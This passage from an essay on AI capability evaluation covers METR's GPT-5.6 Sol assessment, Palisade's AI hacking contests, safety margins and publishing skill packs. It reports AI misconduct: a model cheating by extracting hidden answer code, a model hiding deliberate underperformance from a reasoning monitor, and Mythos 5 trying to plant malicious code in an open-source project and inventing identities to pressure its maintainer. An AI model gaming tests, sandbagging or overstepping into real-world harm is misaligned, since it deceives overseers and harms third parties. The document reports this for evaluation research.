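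OpenAI gave METR much of this for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026) reported receiving the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness for outside assessors. A guide like this passes on the developer's know-how. That helps the second team avoid some easy failures, but it may also make their approach more like the developer's.

METR still couldn't reliably estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time, because the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. More time with the model wouldn't have fixed this without better tasks, so a second team should check the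 test environment as carefully as the skills.

The agreement also limited METR's independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, and METR notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Even so, a developer that uses a second team's failure as evidence of a limit on what an agent can do should agree beforehand that the team may also publish a success.

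### Palisade's two contests

A contest lets many teams try at once. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests that Palisade Research opened to AI agents in March 2025, working with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions.

AI vs. Humans lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Entrants could solve all of them on their own computers. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. Cyber Apocalypse, held a week later, had 62 challenges in more categories and 8,129 human teams. The table shows how many challenges each AI entry solved, with its place among all teams in brackets.

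| Entry | AI vs. Humans, out of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 (20th) | 20 (859th) |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| FCT | 19 (30th) | Not entered |
| Imperturbable | 19 (33rd) | Not entered |
| Cyagent | 18 (34th) | Not entered |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 (65th) | Not entered |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |
| Palisade's Aider | Not entered | 3 (2,953rd) |

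Palisade set the difficulty of AI vs. Humans so that React&Plan, its 2024 agent, would solve about half the challenges. React&Plan solved 14, and four of the seven entries solved 19. Among entries with equal scores, faster ones ranked higher.

CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their harness, while the person behind Imperturbable reached the same score after 17 hours of work. They combined Claude Code with a modified version of the hacking agent EnIGMA and adjusted the prompts. The changes instructed the model to inspect the task before choosing a strategy, stopped it from guessing flags, and recommended tools that it could use easily. A skill could contain the same advice.

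The contest result doesn't show that the other 483 hours were wasted. The top four entries were each one challenge short of a perfect score, so even an agent capable of much harder work would have scored no more than 20. Imperturbable didn't enter Cyber Apocalypse, where a difference might have shown.

Cyber Apocalypse was hard enough to separate the entries, with CAI solving four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. Petrov and Volkov explain that their harness wasn't built to work with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. That can't fully explain the gap, because Palisade's best agent solved at most 5 of the roughly 20 challenges that didn't need external machines.

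CAI's 20 probably isn't a ceiling either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who built it, say they ran it for only three hours. It was in 22nd place when they stopped and fell to 859th as human teams kept working. This is the company's own account, but AISI's results give an independent reason to expect more successes from longer runs.

Contests also show that outsiders sometimes fail to beat the evaluator. In AI vs. Humans, none of the five outside entries solved more challenges than Palisade's Claude Code, which was the ordinary product with a prompt about hacking contests. Palisade's own entry did as well as the best outside ones, although Petrov and Volkov present the high scores as evidence for crowdsourcing. A week later, in Cyber Apocalypse, the only outside entry beat Palisade easily. Two contests are far too few to estimate how often outsiders fail to beat the evaluator, but they show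 that an evaluator can match outsiders on one set of tasks and be far behind them on another.

### Who enters, and who doesn't

The contests were cheap for Palisade because it paid only for results. The prize pool was $7,500, and CAI's developers report receiving $750 for coming first among the AI entries. Over 500 hours, that is $1.50 an hour. The developers had presumably built the harness for other reasons, so a bounty of this size can reveal work that people have already done but won't fund much new work.

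Petrov and Volkov invited nine companies that sell AI hacking tools, expecting them to want the publicity, but none took part. Petrov and Volkov suggest that some of these companies serve particular customers and don't need to prove themselves in public, while others already have a reputation from finding flaws for rewards. They also invited five researchers and AI developers, and two accepted. Three individuals and the company behind CAI got in touch without an invitation.

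Larger prizes may attract more entrants. Neurogrid, a contest for AI agents later in 2025, had 155 teams, and CAI won its top prize of $50,000. But criminal groups and government hacking units are unlikely to reveal their private methods for a prize. So a bounty is better for finding out what skilled hobbyists and small companies can do than for setting an upper limit on what a well-funded attacker can do.

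Contests are also hard to hold before release, when the result would be most useful. Charnock and colleagues warn that even a few chosen evaluators with deeper access could leak confidential information, work out details of the model's design, or misuse a version without refusals. The usual protections, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervising staff, are harder to manage with dozens of strangers. Screening entrants would help, but would also exclude some of the people whose unusual ideas make a contest worthwhile.

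Time is another obstacle, because outside evaluators often get only days with an unreleased model. AISI's own bounty took three months from the close of applications on 14 December 2024 to the deadline for finished work on 15 March 2025.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by collecting the outsiders' skills instead of sharing the model. AISI's bounty also offered to buy or license harnesses that improved agents' performance, and required that they run in Inspect, AISI's own testing software. Outsiders could similarly write skills using public models, and the evaluator could then run the best ones privately on the new model. The outsiders would never see how the new model fails, so the evaluator would still need some time with the new model to adapt their skills to it.

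## Reporting the result and keeping it current

After testing, the evaluator has a score, a folder of skills and many transcripts. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which outsiders' performance it bounds or how hard the team tried to raise it. The evaluator has to state both in writing and update the report when outsiders' methods improve.

### What a usable report states

The entries below are invented, for a test meant to bound a small criminal group.

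| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Outsider assumed | Five people with a week and $50,000, using the hosted model |
| Skills and tools supplied | Six skills with scripts, a command line and a debugger, with version numbers |
| Who wrote the skills | Two penetration testers wrote four, which a model refined, and two are public |
| Work and computing spent | 400 hours of staff time, 50 million tokens per attempt, three attempts at each of 40 tasks |
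| Harnesses tried | Inspect, 38%; Claude Code, 31% |
| Safeguards during the test | Refusals trained out, misuse filters off, no internet access |
| Remaining failures | 74 runs. In 39 the agent attacked the wrong flaw, and two rounds of revision didn't help. In 22 it lost track of a long task. The other 13 had various causes |

A reader can use these entries to check the claim. The group puts in five person-weeks and the team put in ten, so on the rough person-weeks model the team had about a two in three chance of having the best skill set. A reader couldn't work that out from "38%" alone. The losing harness belongs in the report too, because it shows how sensitive the score is to the choice of harness. After a joint exercise in testing agents, AISI repeated a lesson from earlier rounds, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

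The remaining failures take the most work to report, because METR wants a written cause for each one. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI searched 6,390 transcripts for refusals, faulty tool use and characteristic mistakes.

The cause of a failure can change what it means. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed the simulated attack The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial equipment. AISI therefore doesn't conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, though a reader who saw only the failure might.

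Errors in describing the test also matter. Developers publish test results in a document called a system card. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected a passage in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, changing "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Readers of the first version might have expected the score to rise with more tokens.

### METR's two declarations

METR's guidelines also ask the evaluators to declare that:

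- they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, so they don't expect another team to beat their held-out score by much
- any safety margin they used is large enough that their projection, which allows for more elicitation, scale or time, won't seriously underestimate what the model can do

In the declaration about easy improvements, evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week. METR accepts that a team trying 100 different strategies might still find one that does. After release, hundreds of outsiders may well try 100 strategies between them, so the safety margin has to cover whatever they find.

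METR would ideally have someone check both declarations later. Another team would try to raise the score significantly, and someone would compare the agent's future performance with the projection. The comparison works only if the evaluators wrote down a number and a date, such as "no more than 50% on these tasks by next June", because a vague projection like "some further improvement is possible" can't be proved wrong.

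Both declarations also assume that the model was trying. METR suggests an optional check with a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators' procedure works, they should get the model's full score without the password.

Recent results make such checks more important. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which staff told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance, though the test doesn't show that Astra ever underperforms without being told to. An evaluator should therefore report what evidence there is that the model was trying.

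Anthropic checked for underperformance in its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to Anthropic's description, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some transcripts came from a *helpful-only* version of the model, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse. This is a useful check for refusals, but a model that can hide underperformance from a monitor could presumably hide it from a grader too.

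### What developers and institutes disclosed in 2026

The table compares OpenAI's capability assessment of Astra and AISI's post on Mythos Preview with the items above.

| Item | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | AISI on Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider assumed | In biology, novices and experts; in hacking, "well-resourced actors and smaller operations" | No particular outsider |
| Skills and tools | For the expert-led hacking tests, source code, debuggers, disassemblers and web access; no skills mentioned | Network access; nothing on skills |
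| Who wrote the guidance | Nobody in the expert-led tests, by design | Not disclosed |
| Staff hours on elicitation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Computing | Up to 64 subagents, and 12 to 41 hours per target, in the expert-led tests | Up to 50 million tokens on separate exercises and 100 million on simulated attacks, with the number of runs |
| Harnesses tried | Standard Codex in the expert-led tests; elsewhere "a variety of elicitation methods" | Not disclosed |
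| Safeguards | Off for some tests | Not disclosed |
| Remaining failures | Counts of unsolved challenges, mostly without causes | A cause for Cooling Tower |

Neither organisation reports how much human work went into raising the scores, which a reader needs to know for any comparison with an outsider. AISI is more precise about compute, and warns that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably have kept improving beyond that.

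In OpenAI's expert-led hacking tests, specialists could supervise Astra for safety but weren't allowed to give it knowledge or ideas or to influence the direction of its research, which is nearly the opposite of testing with best-case skills. Astra still broke into a browser. Its first exploit, after 29 hours, worked on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These successes are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, which is the ability OpenAI was testing. If Astra had failed, we would have learned little about what it could do with an expert's skills.

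Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The two teams used different targets, and OpenAI's agents had public internet access while Irregular's did not. The card doesn't give Irregular's harness or token limit, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from elicitation.

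The same problem affects comparisons between developers. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, Astra averaged 59% over ten challenges. According to onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*, Anthropic reported 47.0% for Claude Mythos 5 over nine. A different harness or token limit could explain the gap, but the missing challenge alone could not, because even a perfect score on it would raise Mythos 5's average to only about 52%.

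OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal more. It corrects for refusals by counting them as successes. On one test of hands-on biological knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the expert baseline of 80%. On a test of predicting which virus shells will package correctly, Astra scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600. OpenAI concluded from this and three similar tests that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical, its highest risk level, in biology. Beyond the correction for refusals, the assessment includes no stated margin for what better elicitation might add.

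Testing with safeguards switched off is now common, and developers often say when they have done it. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's biological abilities with OpenAI's filters off. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign and found it well short of being able to do so autonomously. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its hacking results reflect Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, and not what an ordinary customer gets.

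AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes its test conditions in unusual detail because something went wrong during the tests. AISI ran a simulated attack exercise 122 times with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters turned off, to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

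Some of those runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. Agents may do worse on some tasks without open internet access, so evaluators should report network conditions alongside the score. Otherwise, a reader could attribute a lower score to a weaker model when the cause was restricted access.

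### Working out a safety margin

Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if outsiders could get an agent to pass 50% of a class of hacking tasks, and the evaluator measures 38%. Whether the developer acts depends on how far above 38% the evaluator expects outsiders to get.

| Past gain used as the margin | Projected score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points, as METR found with GPT-4 | 46% | Release without the extra safeguards |
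| 25 points, close to Naptime's gain on the repaired memory tests | 63% | Add the safeguards first |

Both gains come from real cases, but they lead to opposite decisions. The break-even point is a gain of 12 points, so the evaluator has to argue that no relevant outsider will add that much.

The case for releasing is weaker than the first row suggests. METR's gain could have been as large as 16 points, which would take the projection to 54%. If the 38% comes from 120 independent runs, the top of its 95% confidence interval is also higher, at about 47%, and adding 8 points gives 55%. Combining every worst case would make almost any model look dangerous, but a developer shouldn't treat the lower projection as safe when ordinary sampling error could reverse the decision.

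Neither past gain is an ideal guide, because both started from a weaker set-up than a test with strong skills. The evaluator's own record would be more relevant. If last year's model scored 30% at release and scores 41% on the same tasks with today's best public skills, outsiders' methods have added 11 percentage points in a year. Few evaluators have such a record, which is another reason to do METR's later check.

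Redwood Research accepts imperfect elicitation if a safety margin accounts for it. For now, the size of that margin should depend on whether the developer can undo the decision. For a hosted model with regular retests, 8 points might be defensible. For a model whose weights the developer is about to publish, the evaluator should use a margin closer to 25.

### When to test again

A score describes the skills, harnesses and prices on the day of the test, so the evaluator should watch for changes in them.

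| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a promising skill | Run it on the validation tasks, and on the held-out tasks if it beats the previous best |
| A harness is new or has a major update | Run the best two or three skill sets in it |
| Prices fall | Recalculate the chance of success over more attempts, and rerun with a higher token limit |
| The developer starts selling fine-tuning | Revise the outsider's profile and test a fine-tuned model |
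| An outsider beats the projected score | Repeat the whole test and enlarge the margin |

A test can need repeating as soon as a model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced an update to the company's Codex harness alongside the model, so any test run on the previous version of the harness would have been out of date on release day.

A lower price can matter even if the agent's success rate per attempt stays the same. Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of attempts and the price per attempt falls by 90%. An outsider who could afford 5 independent attempts can then afford 50, and the chance of at least one success rises from 23% to 92%. The evaluator can calculate this without running the model again. If the outsider could use the savings to make each attempt longer, the evaluator does need a new run, as AISI's results with higher token limits showed.

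Retesting reduces risk only if the developer can act on the result, so the fixed-conditions premise needs a model that stays on the developer's servers. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a hosted model, had reached OpenAI's Critical level. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, confirmed the level on 1 September, and limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. If someone published a much better skill next month, OpenAI could extend those refusals to more customers.

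Anthropic has a similar option. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so the company could respond to a bad retest by moving some customers from one form to the other.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, retesting it is useful only for warning defenders and informing the decision about the next model. Restrictions on hosted models also help only until open models catch up. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, restricting a hosted model delays access to its current abilities by months.

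### Whether to publish the skills

A skill pack that gives a good upper bound on what attackers can do is also the best attack guide the team could write, so publishing it can make the model more dangerous. In the earlier invented example with the amateur and the criminal group, publishing the evaluator's own skill would raise the amateur's ceiling from 45% to 55%.

Evaluators still have good reasons to publish their skills. Outsiders can't check a pack for leaked answers without reading it, and a second team can't build on skills it hasn't seen. Defenders could use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems. If an evaluator keeps everything secret, readers have to take the bound on trust, and a developer has an interest in a low score. Publishing may also add little risk if the skills only collect well-known methods, although this reason is weaker because choosing and combining the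 right methods is often most of the work.

OpenAI wrote detailed scenarios of biological attacks to test its safeguards, withheld them from the public, and showed them to selected outside reviewers. An evaluator could handle a hazardous skill pack the same way by giving it to a government institute and an independent team, which would then publish their verdicts. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, so that reviewers can confirm they have the version used in the test. The weakness of this arrangement is that the evaluator chooses the reviewers.

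Withholding the files may not be enough if the public description is detailed. SecureBio's ReproBAIT test measures how well agents can rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance on six tasks, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rebuilding a skill from a good description is probably easier than rebuilding a trained model, so the public version should give a dangerous skill's purpose, length and authors but leave out the steps.

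Much of the pack won't be dangerous. Advice on preserving an agent's memory or checking a finished file helps with almost any task, and other evaluators need it to avoid under-elicitation. The evaluator can publish those skills and restrict the ones that contain attack methods. If a skill exploits a particular software flaw, the evaluator can tell the maintainers first and publish the skill after they fix it, as security researchers often do. Biological methods have no equivalent of a software patch, so the case for restricting those skills doesn't weaken in the same way.
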